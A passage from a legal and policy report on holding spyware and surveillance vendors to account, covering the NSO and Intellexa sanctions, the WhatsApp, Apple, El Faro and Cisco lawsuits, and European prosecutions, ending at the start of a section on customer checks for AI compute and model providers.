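Sandvine provides the best evidence that they have. Within months of the listing, it changed its owners, its leadership and its list of countries, and it said it had consulted the US government as part of the process. Sandvine sold to large commercial internet providers, many of them in democracies, so it had a legitimate business to save, which probably made it unusually responsive. NSO and Intellexa sell spyware to governments, which are less likely to be put off by a supplier's reputation.

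The results are weaker for those two companies. NSO's lobbying shows that the listing hurts, but it has tried harder to get off the list than to show that its customers have stopped abusing Pegasus. In February 2025, more than three years after the listing, Amnesty found that someone had used Pegasus to target two journalists in Serbia. Intellexa may have lost business in 2025, but press exposure and the prosecution in Greece could also have caused that.

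The market as a whole has not shrunk. The Atlantic Council's count of entities in the trade has risen since 2024, though some of the increase may reflect better research. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre estimated in April 2026 that about 100 countries had access to spyware or similar tools that could be used against British systems.

American investment is more revealing because a blacklist is meant partly to deter investors. When AE Industrial bought Paragon, half the price went to two venture capital funds, including Boston's Battery Ventures, according to an Israeli press report cited by The Record. Paragon was then the vendor that had tried hardest to stay within American policy. The sale is consistent with the idea that the measures steered money towards vendors the US government had not punished, even if they did not reduce the total.

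The announced purchase of NSO is harder to explain this way. Its new investors chose a company that was already on the Entity List, and presumably expected to get it removed or to work around the listing. Biden's White House had warned American companies against buying NSO. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks pressure on the industry peaked under Biden, told NPR that "we're starting to see erosion". A vendor that expects a friendlier administration next has a reason to hire lobbyists and wait, especially if real reform would mean giving up its most profitable customers.

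## Civil lawsuits by platforms and victims

A private lawsuit continues whoever is in office, whereas a blacklisted vendor can wait for a friendlier administration. WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 and won a verdict in 2025. People who say vendors helped governments spy on them have done much worse in American courts, where judges have dismissed most of the best-known cases before anyone tested the evidence.

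### What a plaintiff has to get past

Suppose one of Alder's government customers hacks a journalist's phone, and she sues Alder in California. The court needs legal power over Alder, a foreign company, which is called personal jurisdiction. It will ask whether Alder aimed its own conduct at California or the United States. Even if the court has jurisdiction, it can decline the case if another country's courts are much better placed to hear it. This doctrine, forum non conveniens, has caused trouble for people suing spyware makers, according to CyberScoop's *Appeals court clears path for El Salvadoran journos to sue spyware maker*.

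Alder will probably also claim immunity, arguing that it was only acting for a foreign government and that American courts usually cannot hear claims against one. If that defense fails, the journalist still needs a law that lets her sue Alder for what it did. A law that covers only the person who did the spying will not help her, because an officer at the ministry chose her as a target and Alder supplied the tool.

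### NSO's claim to its customers' immunity

According to Lawfare's *Unpacking WhatsApp's Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*, WhatsApp sued NSO on 29 October 2019 over attacks on about 1,400 phones. Law Street Media's *WhatsApp Secures Appellate Win Against NSO Group in Phone Hacking Case* lists four claims: violations of the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute, breach of contract, and interference with WhatsApp's property.

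NSO argued that an older immunity, developed by judges, should protect private companies that work for foreign governments, though it did not claim to be part of a foreign state itself. The argument has some logic, since a court that holds a vendor liable for a hack ordered by a government comes close to judging that government. But the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press pointed out that a win for NSO would have made spyware companies almost impossible to sue in the United States.

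The trial court rejected NSO's immunity defence in July 2020. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also rejected it in November 2021, on broader grounds. It held that Congress had defined "foreign state" in the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, and that judges could not extend immunity to a company outside that definition. The Supreme Court declined to hear NSO's appeal on immunity in January 2023.

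Having a government customer therefore does not make the vendor immune. The government usually is immune, so the vendor may be the only party a victim can hope to sue in an American court. But the immunity defence did delay the case. The Supreme Court's decision came more than three years after WhatsApp's complaint, and by then no court had ruled on what NSO did.

### Why NSO lost

In December 2024 Judge Hamilton held NSO liable, without a trial, for violating the two computer-crime statutes and breaking WhatsApp's terms of service. She found that NSO's installation server had sent messages through WhatsApp's Californian servers 43 times in May 2019, according to *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts* (Rijo, 2026).

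All of these grounds concern what NSO did to WhatsApp. Even if all 1,400 targets had been terrorists, NSO would still have used WhatsApp's servers without permission and broken its terms. And if NSO had infected a journalist's phone without using WhatsApp, the company would have had no claim. The ruling gives vendors a reason to avoid American platforms but little reason to choose their customers more carefully.

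The ruling still matters for customer misuse, because a vendor that supplies servers and keeps its product working can no longer assume that the law will treat it as only a seller.

### How $167 million became $4 million

In May 2025 a jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and about $167.3 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant and deter others. On 17 October 2025 Hamilton ruled that the punitive award, about 376 times the compensation, was excessive and reduced it to nine times the compensation (Kovacs, 2025, *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million*).

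| | Jury's award | After the reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | $444,719 | $444,719 |
| Punitive damages | About $167.3 million | 9 × $444,719 = $4,002,471 |
| Total | About $167.7 million | $4,447,190 |

The multiple of nine reflects a constitutional limit. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be lawful.

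The reduced judgment comes to about $3,200 for each phone, and none of it goes to the phones' owners. The total is also less than NSO spent on lobbying in the United States between 2020 and 2024. Limiting punitive damages to a multiple of compensatory damages makes sense as a check on juries, but here it ties the punishment to WhatsApp's own losses. A platform that repairs a breach quickly will have small losses, even if people went to prison because of their stolen messages.

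### The injunction and the appeal

The injunction that Hamilton issued the same day probably matters more to NSO than the money. It bars NSO from developing, using, selling or licensing any technology that interacts with WhatsApp, or from creating WhatsApp accounts, without WhatsApp's permission. NSO also may not do so through an intermediary, and must destroy any code that depends on the platform. In explaining the order, Hamilton noted the harm to a business that sells privacy, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*.

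The injunction restricts how NSO attacks phones, but not which customers it serves. It would not stop a government that used Pegasus against journalists through WhatsApp from remaining a customer and using another way to attack phones.

Smalley (2025) reported in *USA* that NSO appealed in November 2025 and called the outcome "catastrophic" for its business. NSO did not obtain a stay suspending the injunction during the appeal. It is challenging the liability findings, the injunction and the damages, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026). In May 2026 eleven organisations, including Access Now and EFF, supported WhatsApp in Access Now's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). In August NSO argued that if the appeals court reversed any part of the judgment, it should also cancel WhatsApp's fee award, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to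 WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026). Nobody had reported a decision by early December 2026.

### WhatsApp's failed contempt motion

On 8 June 2026 WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for breaking the injunction. According to *WhatsApp Discovers NSO Group-Linked Spearphishing Attempts* (Muncaster, 2026), users had reported new phishing messages that tried to trick them into opening a malicious link, and WhatsApp connected the messages to NSO. WhatsApp published three of the web domains involved.

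It relied on a written statement from one witness, Andrew Blaich, an investigator at WhatsApp's owner, Meta. Blaich said he had found 23 new WhatsApp accounts with features that Meta had previously linked to NSO's testing. These included how the accounts were registered, information about the devices, and connections to servers that NSO was known to control. He did not give the underlying details because WhatsApp feared that NSO and other spyware companies would learn how to avoid detection.

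Hamilton denied the motion on 16 October. Contempt requires "clear and convincing evidence", and she could not check Blaich's conclusions. She wrote that WhatsApp "took a calculated risk" by limiting the detail (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). She did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction.

Natalia Krapiva of Access Now warned that demanding such disclosures would lead to "complete impunity for the spyware industry". Her concern about detection methods is justified, but Judge Hamilton's position is reasonable. A court should not punish a company for breaking an order just because its opponent's employee says it did, without showing how he knows. Hamilton had already sanctioned NSO for withholding its code, so she could hardly accept the same secrecy from WhatsApp on a point that WhatsApp had to prove.

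As a compromise, the court could appoint an independent expert to examine the detection methods in confidence and report on whether they support the attribution to NSO. NSO would object that it could not fully challenge evidence it had not seen, so its outside lawyers might also need access, under strict limits. Without some such arrangement, WhatsApp will struggle to enforce the injunction against a company whose business involves hiding its activity.

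### Why Apple gave up

Apple sued NSO in November 2021 over attacks on its users. Its claims included violations of the federal computer-crime statute and California's unfair competition law. In January 2024, Judge James Donato refused "in all respects" to dismiss the case or send it to Israel, according to MacRumors' *Apple Wins Early Victory Against Spyware Maker NSO Group in Court* (2024).

Eight months later Apple asked to drop the suit. It said continuing risked exposing "vital security information", because each side in an American lawsuit can demand documents from the other. *NSO Group Liable Under CFAA for Hacking WhatsApp Servers*, by the American privacy group EPIC, put more weight on NSO's habit of withholding evidence. Both reasons could have applied, since Apple would have had to reveal its methods while getting little evidence from NSO in return.

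Apple could afford the litigation and had overcome the jurisdictional obstacle, but it decided the case was not worth the risk. Platforms have their own interests to protect, and a victim who relies on a platform to sue cannot stop it from withdrawing.

### When victims sue for themselves

Some victims have gone to court themselves. The table compares their main American suits over phone hacking with those of the two platforms.

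| Plaintiff | Year filed | Connection to the place of the suit | Latest reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 2019 | NSO used its Californian servers | Won, with NSO's appeal pending |
| Apple | 2021 | Based in California | Withdrew in 2024 |
| Loujain Alhathloul, Saudi activist | 2021 | In the United States during part of the alleged hacking | Computer-crime claims went ahead in August 2025 |
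| El Faro journalists, El Salvador | 2022 | Alleged use of Apple servers in California | Lost in September 2026, with an appeal planned |
| Hanan Elatr Khashoggi | 2023 | Claimed link to Virginia | Lost on appeal in May 2025 |

Journalists and other staff at El Faro, an independent Salvadoran news organisation, suffered at least 226 Pegasus infections between June 2020 and November 2021, and the attacks became more frequent around major stories. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Dada v. NSO Group* explains that the plaintiffs wanted NSO to return and delete their data and to name the client that ordered the surveillance. WhatsApp's victory did not give its users either remedy.

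The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which had kept Apple's case, dismissed El Faro's in March 2024. Its *Order granting MTD* (2024) explained that the plaintiffs, defendants and conduct were all foreign. The only apparent link to California was an allegation that some of the Apple servers involved were there. In July 2025 the Ninth Circuit set aside the dismissal, over one judge's dissent, in *Dada v. NSO Group Technologies Ltd* (2025). It told the trial court to reconsider but did not hold that the case belonged in California.

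On 30 September 2026 a different judge dismissed the suit again, this time for lack of personal jurisdiction (Smalley, 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*). The journalists' lawyers said they would appeal (Knight First Amendment Institute, *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*).

The change of ground weakens an argument in EPIC's *When Courts Reach the Merits, Spyware Loses*, which held that NSO could no longer complain of inconvenience because its witnesses had travelled to California to testify in the WhatsApp trial. That is a good answer to forum non conveniens, but it does not help with personal jurisdiction, which depends on where the defendant aimed its conduct, not on whether it can get to the courtroom.

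The widow of the murdered Saudi journalist Jamal Khashoggi met the same obstacle. She alleged that NSO's spyware had been on her phone and that the surveillance contributed to his death in 2018. The Record reported that the trial judge, Leonie Brinkema, rejected NSO's argument that the suit was a way round the immunity of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but still dismissed it. In May 2025 the federal appeals court that covers Virginia upheld the dismissal because she had not shown that NSO directed its conduct at Virginia (Floyd, 2025; Eslinger, 2025).

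Alhathloul sued DarkMatter, an Emirati company, and three of its former executives over spying that she says enabled her imprisonment and torture in Saudi Arabia. In March 2023 Judge Karin Immergut dismissed her first complaint, which relied partly on Apple's American servers. In a passage reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy, Immergut reasoned that the location a third party chooses for its servers does not show that a foreign defendant aimed its conduct there.

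Alhathloul amended her complaint, and in August 2025 the same judge found enough to establish jurisdiction at that stage. The U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Opinion and Order on Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (2025) bases that finding on the allegation that the defendants committed the wrong while Alhathloul was in the United States, and on their other American contacts. EFF, which represents Alhathloul, said no human rights case of this kind had gone as far under the computer-crime statute.

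The rule about servers is sensible, because without it almost any dispute involving an American internet service could end up in an American court. But it can also let a platform sue over an attack when the person spied on cannot. A victim who visited the United States during the hacking may be able to sue, while a colleague who stayed in her own country cannot, even though the vendor treated them the same way.

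### Cisco and the Golden Shield

Cisco Systems, the network equipment maker, is based in California, so it could not dispute an American court's jurisdiction over it. Its case depended on whether any law gave the plaintiffs a claim.

In 2011 practitioners of Falun Gong, a religious movement that China outlawed in 1999, sued Cisco and two of its executives. They alleged that the company had helped design and build the Golden Shield, a nationwide surveillance system that Chinese authorities used to find, arrest and torture believers. According to the complaint, Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build it themselves, and Cisco engineers in San Jose continued to support and improve it after delivery. The plaintiffs also alleged that Cisco promised in its marketing to serve the Communist Party's campaign against Falun Gong and called the movement's members "viruses" in internal files. No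 court has decided whether these allegations are true. If they are, Cisco helped build a system whose specification included persecution, rather than selling a general product that its customer later misused.

The plaintiffs relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets foreigners sue in federal courts for wrongs that violate international law. They argued that Cisco aided and abetted torture, forced labour and other abuses. One plaintiff, an American citizen, also sued the two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991.

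The trial court dismissed the case in 2014, and the Ninth Circuit revived it in 2023. Judge Morgan Christen, who partly dissented, accepted that defendants could be liable for aiding and abetting in an appropriate case. She objected to allowing such a claim here because the plaintiffs would have to prove that the Chinese government had broken international law, which could harm U.S.-China relations.

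The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit on 23 June 2026, by six votes to three on the Alien Tort Statute. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) held that courts may not create any new claims for violations of international law. Because this prevents victims from suing a torturer under the statute, it also prevents them from suing a company for assisting him. The opinion did not decide how much help a vendor must give, or what it must know, before it is complicit.

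Barrett started from the wording of the statute, which gives courts the power to hear cases but does not create a right to sue. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court had still left judges limited room to recognise such rights. Barrett gave two reasons why they should no longer do so. These cases inherently touch on foreign policy, which belongs to the president and Congress, and creating rights to sue is Congress's job. Under the Court's recent decisions, judges should not create a right to sue if there is even one sound reason to leave the matter to Congress, and she thought there would always be one. Congress had also shown that it could act, by passing the torture statute.

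Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that the Court was overruling its 2004 decision without admitting it. Cisco had not disputed that international law forbids the abuses or that it recognises aiding and abetting. Both Congress and successive administrations had condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, and China had not objected to the lawsuit, as it had to an earlier one. She would have let judges stop particular cases that threatened foreign relations. She also said the statute had not flooded the courts, citing a study that found only 300 suits up to 2022, of which 52 had succeeded.

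The justices disagreed most sharply over three claims that the majority left in place: attacks on ambassadors, violations of safe conduct and piracy. The statute does not mention these either, and Sotomayor asked why judges could recognise them but not torture or genocide. Barrett answered that lawyers in 1789 believed judges discovered such law rather than made it, and that the Court had no need to revisit claims on which people might have relied. Her answer explains why a modern court might hesitate to add claims, but it explains less well why Congress would have wanted only three, since Sotomayor cited opinions from the 1790s in which American officials applied the statute to other wrongs.

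The justices ruled eight to one on the torture statute, which allows a claim against anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. The majority read this as covering those who cause torture, not those who merely help. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan agreed with the outcome but not with all the reasoning. Sotomayor dissented because she thought that a company that knowingly equipped a torture chamber had subjected the victims to torture.

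### The routes that remain

The decision mainly protects American companies. The Supreme Court had already ruled in 2018 that foreign corporations could not be sued under the Alien Tort Statute, so the statute posed little risk to NSO. An American vendor that worked on a repressive system from its own offices was one of the few defendants that victims could still sue under it.

The effects soon spread beyond technology cases. A federal appeals court overturned a $42 million jury verdict for detainees tortured at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part I*. The plaintiffs lost because the Supreme Court had eliminated the type of claim they had brought.

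Computer-crime law is still available and has produced the best results against spyware, but it deals with unauthorised access. A government that monitors its own network with equipment it bought, or films its own streets, has not obviously broken into anything. The law that worked against NSO would therefore be a poor fit for the Golden Shield or the cameras in Xinjiang.

The Cisco plaintiffs are now trying state-law claims, including ordinary personal injury claims. They argue that the federal court can hear these claims because the plaintiffs are foreigners suing an American company. Cisco's side responds that the plaintiffs forfeited part of this argument by not raising it in time, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Fallout from Cisco in Human Rights Cases, Part II*. State law might fill some of the gap, but the events began more than 20 years ago, and the courts would first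 have to decide which country's or state's law applies.

*The End of the ATS Road* (2026), by the American law firm Arnold & Porter, also mentions federal statutes on terrorism and human trafficking, and claims under foreign law. The terrorism and trafficking statutes would fit only unusual surveillance cases. The torture statute still allows suits against a person who orders torture, but a vendor's executive will seldom have done that. Congress could create a right to sue companies that knowingly assist repression, and the majority's reasoning would not prevent it from doing so.

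British courts have been more open to suits against the customer. In *Al-Masarir v Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2022), the High Court in London allowed Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist living in Britain, to sue Saudi Arabia over alleged Pegasus attacks on his phones. British law makes an exception to state immunity for personal injury caused by an act in the United Kingdom. American law has a similar exception, but in *Doe v. Federal Democratic Republic of Ethiopia* (2017) a federal appeals court refused to apply it to spyware on a computer in Maryland, because part of the wrong had taken place abroad. A claimant like Al-Masarir asks the court to decide whether the government was entitled to spy on him, which WhatsApp did not do in its case. But NSO was not a defendant, so a judgment against Saudi Arabia would not require the vendor to pay anything or change how it chooses customers.

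## Criminal cases against vendors and their executives

Victims who sue must find their own evidence and can usually win only money. Prosecutors can search offices and seize accounts, and a conviction can send an executive to prison. Authorities in Greece, France, Germany and Spain have investigated surveillance vendors or their executives. Only the Greek case is known to have led to convictions, and those are under appeal.

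### Two ways to charge a vendor

Prosecutors can accuse a vendor of committing a crime itself, such as breaking into a phone or exporting spyware without a licence, or of complicity, which means helping the customer commit a crime such as torture.

Suppose a ministry uses spyware from Alder, the invented vendor, to find a journalist, and then tortures her. To convict Alder's managers of illegal access, prosecutors must show that the managers deliberately took part in breaking into a phone without a legal right to do so. Prosecutors don't have to show that the managers knew whose phone it was or what the ministry would do to her. An export case requires even less proof about the victim. It depends on whether the product needed a licence, whether Alder had one, and whether the managers knew what they were sending and where. German law generally treats a deliberate breach of export rules as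 a crime and a careless one as a regulatory offence.

To establish complicity, prosecutors must prove the torture, connect the spyware to it and show what the managers knew when they helped. The French penal code requires an accomplice to have helped "knowingly". In September 2021, France's highest court, the Cour de cassation, explained this requirement in the case of Lafarge, a cement company accused of paying armed groups in Syria. It is enough that an accomplice to crimes against humanity knows that the perpetrators are committing such crimes, or are about to, and makes the crimes easier to commit. The accomplice does not have to share the perpetrators' aims or approve of their acts.

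The International Criminal Court's statute is stricter, since it generally requires an accomplice to act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. A vendor could answer that its purpose was profit. That defense would fail under the French test, but no French trial has yet settled how specific a vendor's knowledge must be. Alder's managers, for example, may have known that the ministry tortured prisoners without knowing that it would use their product to choose its victims.

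Still, complicity is the only one of these charges that directly concerns the vendor's choice of customer. A valid warrant may make it lawful to access a journalist's phone, and a licence makes the export lawful, however bad the buyer's record. The Polish company that exported interception equipment to Rwanda had its government's permission, so it could hardly be guilty of unlicensed export.

### The Intellexa convictions in Greece

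The Greek scandal broke in 2022, when Thanasis Koukakis, a financial journalist, and the leader of a centre-left party said they had been targets of Predator. Citizen Lab had confirmed that Koukakis's phone was infected. The head of the EYP, the state intelligence service, lost his job. The Greek data protection authority later identified 87 people who had been sent messages containing Predator links.

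On 26 February 2026 an Athens court convicted four people linked to Intellexa, including its founder, Tal Dilian. The charges were accessing computer systems illegally, breaking data protection law and violating the secrecy of telecommunications. Jonathan Rozen, a fellow at Harvard's Carr-Ryan Center for Human Rights, reports that all were misdemeanours and that the four denied wrongdoing. The court imposed a combined 126 years and eight months in prison, but Rijtano reports that the defendants face at most eight years. The court suspended the sentences pending appeal and sent the case back to prosecutors for further investigation.

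No official stood trial. In July 2024 a prosecutor at the Greek Supreme Court found no evidence that any state agency had used Predator, and shelved that part of the inquiry. Critics found this hard to believe, because the Greek press had reported that the EYP was wiretapping 27 of the 87 Predator targets. The overlap is a good reason to ask who bought the spyware, though it does not prove that the agency did. The government denies buying or using it.

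Dilian's defence has made the question more awkward for the Greek state. In December 2025 his lawyer denied any connection to "events in Greece" and said that governments "bear full responsibility" for using such tools after buying them. By July 2026 a lawyer for the victims, Zacharias Kesses, had asked the Supreme Court prosecutor to reopen the shelved inquiry, relying on a document Dilian had filed in an Israeli court. *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission* (Carassava, 2026) described the document as an admission that Dilian had sold Predator to the Greek authorities. The opposition party PASOK was more careful, saying that in the filing Dilian implied a sale to the state and denied any part in the spyware's use, the Greek broadcaster Skai reported.

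If that account is true, it would help Dilian argue that someone else did the hacking and give prosecutors a reason to question officials. But it would not necessarily clear him. Intellexa's training video shows staff connected to a customer's live system, so a sale to a government would not prove that the company stayed out of the operation. In November, Kesses was still complaining of gaps in the prosecutors' work and of political pressure on behalf of the people convicted, according to Dnews' *Ζαχαρίας Κεσσές «NB Daily»: «Μην κάνεις μήνυση και εδώ είμαστε»* (2026).

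Eight victims have since sued Intellexa's Athens company and people they believe were linked to it. The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026) reports that each wants €1 million for moral harm.

### Amesys, Nexa and complicity in torture

In 2007 the French company Amesys agreed to sell Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya a system for intercepting and analysing communications. Two human rights organisations, the international federation FIDH and France's Ligue des droits de l'Homme, filed a criminal complaint on 19 October 2011. TRIAL International's *Amesys and two of its executives* describes what followed.

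The Paris prosecutor saw too little evidence to investigate, but an investigating judge opened a case in May 2012, and an appeal court allowed it to continue in January 2013. Six Libyan victims eventually joined. One said that the security services had arrested and tortured him at the end of 2009. FIDH takes this as a sign that the services were using the Amesys system well before the 2011 uprising. Investigators also obtained files from Libya's internal security service showing that it tracked opponents by their email addresses. Such files help connect the product to the person tortured, which is the most difficult link to establish in a complicity case.

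In June and July 2021, judges charged Amesys, two executives and two employees with complicity in torture. Those charged included Philippe Vannier, chief executive of Amesys until 2010 (Elzas, 2021, *French executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies face torture charges*). This type of charge, called *mise en examen*, means judges see serious or consistent evidence against a suspect, but it does not send anyone to trial. In November 2022, the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the charges against the company and the two executives and cancelled those against the employees.

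A second case concerns Egypt. According to FIDH, the French magazine Télérama reported in 2017 that Amesys had changed its name and shareholders to sell to President Sisi's government. The two groups filed another complaint that November. In 2021 judges charged three current and former executives of the renamed company, Nexa Technologies, with complicity in torture and enforced disappearances. The Court of Appeal quashed the charges against Nexa and its managers in December 2022 but left the inquiry open, VOA reported.

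Nexa Technologies (2024) denied selling spyware to Egypt. It said its product recorded only which internet addresses connected to which servers, without content or precise locations. It added that the sale had gone through French export control, which had not refused it, and that the customer removed the system around 2019. It claimed the court dropped the charges for these reasons.

The technical point is relevant to complicity because a tool that reveals less may contribute less to an arrest, but a record of who contacted which server can still help the police find someone. The export argument is weaker. Approval would protect Nexa from a charge of unlicensed export but would not show what the managers knew about Egyptian prisons.

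After the Amesys ruling, FIDH prematurely declared that surveillance companies could "no longer hide behind an alleged ignorance" of what their products do. The court quashed the Nexa charges the following month. The Amesys investigation was unfinished in April 2025, when TRIAL International last updated its account. By then the appeal court had ordered the judges to take further steps, and they had appointed a technical expert. In May 2026, Human Rights Watch described the French cases as still under way and said the executives denied the charges. Neither case is known to have reached trial, fifteen years after the first complaint.

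### FinFisher's export case and NSO in Spain

German prosecutors chose the simpler charge against FinFisher, by then a Munich company separate from Gamma. In 2019 four organisations, including the Society for Civil Rights and the German section of Reporters Without Borders, filed a complaint after researchers found FinFisher's spyware on a website aimed at the Turkish opposition. Investigators searched the company's premises in October 2020. After prosecutors moved to seize its accounts, FinFisher entered insolvency in early 2022 and closed.

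In May 2023, after the company had closed, Munich prosecutors charged four of its former directors with deliberately breaking export licensing rules. They alleged that the company had agreed in 2015 to supply Turkish intelligence for about €5 million, and had used a Bulgarian company to hide the export from Germany. If prosecutors can prove the export route and the missing licence, they do not have to show that Turkey hacked anyone. No verdict is publicly known. Rijtano describes the Greek convictions as the first of their kind in Europe, which suggests that the Munich case had not produced a verdict by November 2026.

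Spanish investigators have struggled to reach suspects and evidence abroad. In 2022, a National Court judge opened an inquiry into the use of Pegasus against the prime minister, Pedro Sánchez. He closed it in July 2023 because Israel had not answered his requests for help, then reopened it in 2024 after France offered information from its own investigation.

In a separate case in Barcelona, Andreu Van den Eynde, a lawyer for Catalan politicians, complained that someone had hacked his phone with NSO's Pegasus. In early 2025 the provincial court overturned a judge's refusal and ruled that NSO's two founders and an executive of affiliated companies could be investigated as suspects. The ruling did not establish that they had committed a crime, and by November 2026 nobody had been convicted. Spanish victims told Rijtano that state secrecy still kept them from learning even basic facts about the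 surveillance.

### Who is accused in Poland

The Polish cases concern the customer's use of Pegasus, and none of the publicly identified suspects worked for NSO. A team of prosecutors has been investigating since April 2024, according to *Informacja o stanie postępowań dotyczących stosowania systemu Pegasus*, a status report from the National Prosecutor's Office (Prokuratura Krajowa). On 1 December 2026 the office put the number of suspects at nine. That figure is a running total across three proceedings, according to Monroy (2026), in *Pegasus scandal in Poland*, though some coverage made it sound like a new round of charges.

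Earlier announcements appear to account for six of the nine:

- In February 2026 prosecutors charged two former intelligence chiefs with letting Pegasus operate without the required security accreditation. Both deny wrongdoing.
- In June they announced charges against a serving director at the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau, which ran Pegasus, and added to existing charges against two former officers. The charges include abuse of power and falsifying official statements, and a lawyer was among the targets, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Zarzuty dla trzech osób z CBA ws. Pegasusa* (2026).
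- In November they charged a former national police chief with neglect of duty, which he denies, as Gazeta.pl's *Afera Pegasusa. Były komendant główny z zarzutami* reports.

On 3 December prosecutors were expected to charge more senior figures: former justice minister Zbigniew Ziobro, suspended Constitutional Tribunal president Bogdan Święczkowski, and two former prosecutors, according to Haberler's *Polonya'da Pegasus soruşturmasında Ziobro ve Swieczkowski'ye suçlama bekleniyor* (2026).

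The investigation has also produced evidence about the vendor. In October the prosecutors published findings by Poland's Internal Security Agency that the server used to infect phones "remained under the manufacturer's exclusive control". Smalley (2026) reports in *Spyware manufacturer had access to data harvested by former Polish government* that the Central Anti-Corruption Bureau also lacked passwords to many administrator accounts. Investigators also said that NSO had harvested data and sent it to Israel. But in December the justice minister, Waldemar Żurek, confirmed only that NSO had the technical means to access the data, and did not say whether it had used them.

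If NSO controlled the infection server, that could matter in a case of illegal access, because it would make NSO a participant in each attack. NSO would presumably answer that it acted on the authority of a Polish state agency. Prosecutors would then have to show either that the authority was invalid and NSO's staff knew this, or that NSO took data for itself.

### Duration, outcome and deterrence

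| Case | Main accusation | Began | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellexa, Greece | Illegal access | 2022 | Four convicted in 2026, sentences suspended pending appeal |
| Amesys, France | Complicity in torture in Libya | 2011 | Company and two executives charged, no trial |
| Nexa, France | Complicity in torture and disappearances in Egypt | 2017 | Charges quashed in 2022, inquiry left open |
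| FinFisher, Germany | Unlicensed export | 2019 | Four former directors charged in 2023, no known verdict |
| NSO, Spain | Illegal access | 2022 | Executives may be investigated, no conviction |
| Pegasus, Poland | Officials' misuse or neglect of duty | 2024 | Nine suspects, none known to be from NSO |

The Greek prosecutors had a simpler charge, victims in Greece, and an Intellexa company in Athens. The Paris judges needed evidence from Libya and had to connect a sale to crimes committed by another government. Cases based on export charges can also move slowly, as Germany's has.

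When judges brought the French charges in 2021, Amnesty said the charges showed vendors that they were "not above the law", according to SecurityWeek. A manager who has watched the case since then might conclude otherwise, because the Libyan contract is now 19 years old and nobody has gone to prison for it. The Greek case is a more credible warning, but it is too recent for anyone to measure its effect, which would weaken if the appeal succeeded. It also does little to deter officials. Sophie in 't Veld, who led the European Parliament's work on its spyware inquiry, told Rijtano that governments "feel safe, untouchable".

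Even so, the threat of prosecution may deter executives more than the threat of a fine on their company. FinFisher closed before its case reached a verdict, and Amesys's business continued under another name. Owners can move staff and code to a new company and leave the old one with the debt, but a founder keeps his criminal record, which licensing officials, banks and investors can find. Courts can also restrict a person before a case is over. In May 2026, Lafarge's former chief executive and his deputy had to pay bail and stay in mainland France as conditions of leaving custody, according to the Cour d'appel de Paris's *Demandes de mise en liberté dans le dossier de financement du terrorisme* (2026).

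The threat of prosecution depends on being able to arrest the person. Ziobro fled to Hungary and then to the United States, and Poland has had to ask Washington to extradite him. A foreign vendor's executives can avoid arrest by not travelling. People with little power over a sale can also be held personally liable, which is one reason to focus on those who approved it.

Complicity charges depend on what an executive knew, so they too can give executives a reason not to ask what a customer is doing. Courts could reduce that incentive by treating deliberately ignoring obvious signs as knowledge, as Germany's export office already proposes for the duty to report.

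## The customer checks AI and computing providers now face

American export rules already treat some deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Since 19 November 2026, this standard has applied to anyone who supplies AI chips to a data centre abroad that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

Someone who wants to misuse AI needs a model and computers to run it on, and the companies that supply either one can check their customers. Compute providers rent out the computers. Model providers sell access to hosted models, which customers use over the internet instead of running themselves. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the developer's knowledge, so the compute provider may be the only company able to check the user. Governments have mostly made rules about computing and left most checks on model users to the companies.

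| Measure | Status | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | US proposal, 2024 | Computing |
| Licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese and certain other customers | US law since 19 November 2026 | Computing |
| Identity checks, regional bans and vetted access | Company policy | Models |
| Government access to top models before release | US voluntary framework, 2026 | Models |
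| Reducing serious risks from the most capable models | EU law, with a voluntary code | Models |
| Reporting dangerous users to the police | Mostly company policy | Models |

### The proposed identity checks for cloud customers

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed an order telling the Commerce Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers of American cloud companies. The order was a response to hackers who rented American servers and moved on before investigators could obtain the records. Foreign resellers made the hackers harder to trace.

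The Commerce Department published its proposal in January 2024. A cloud company would have to collect each customer's name, address, payment details and IP addresses, find out whether the customer or its owners were foreign, and verify the identity of those who were. Its foreign resellers would have to do the same. A second part, based on President Biden's 2023 order on AI, would require cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks.

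The Commerce Department had not issued a final rule when Biden left office, and Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back. The 2021 order instructs the department, so it does not itself require cloud companies to check their customers. The proposed rule came close to the first duty of banks, which is to establish who the customer is and who owns it, but it would have done less to establish what most customers wanted the servers for.

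### When renting a chip was not exporting it

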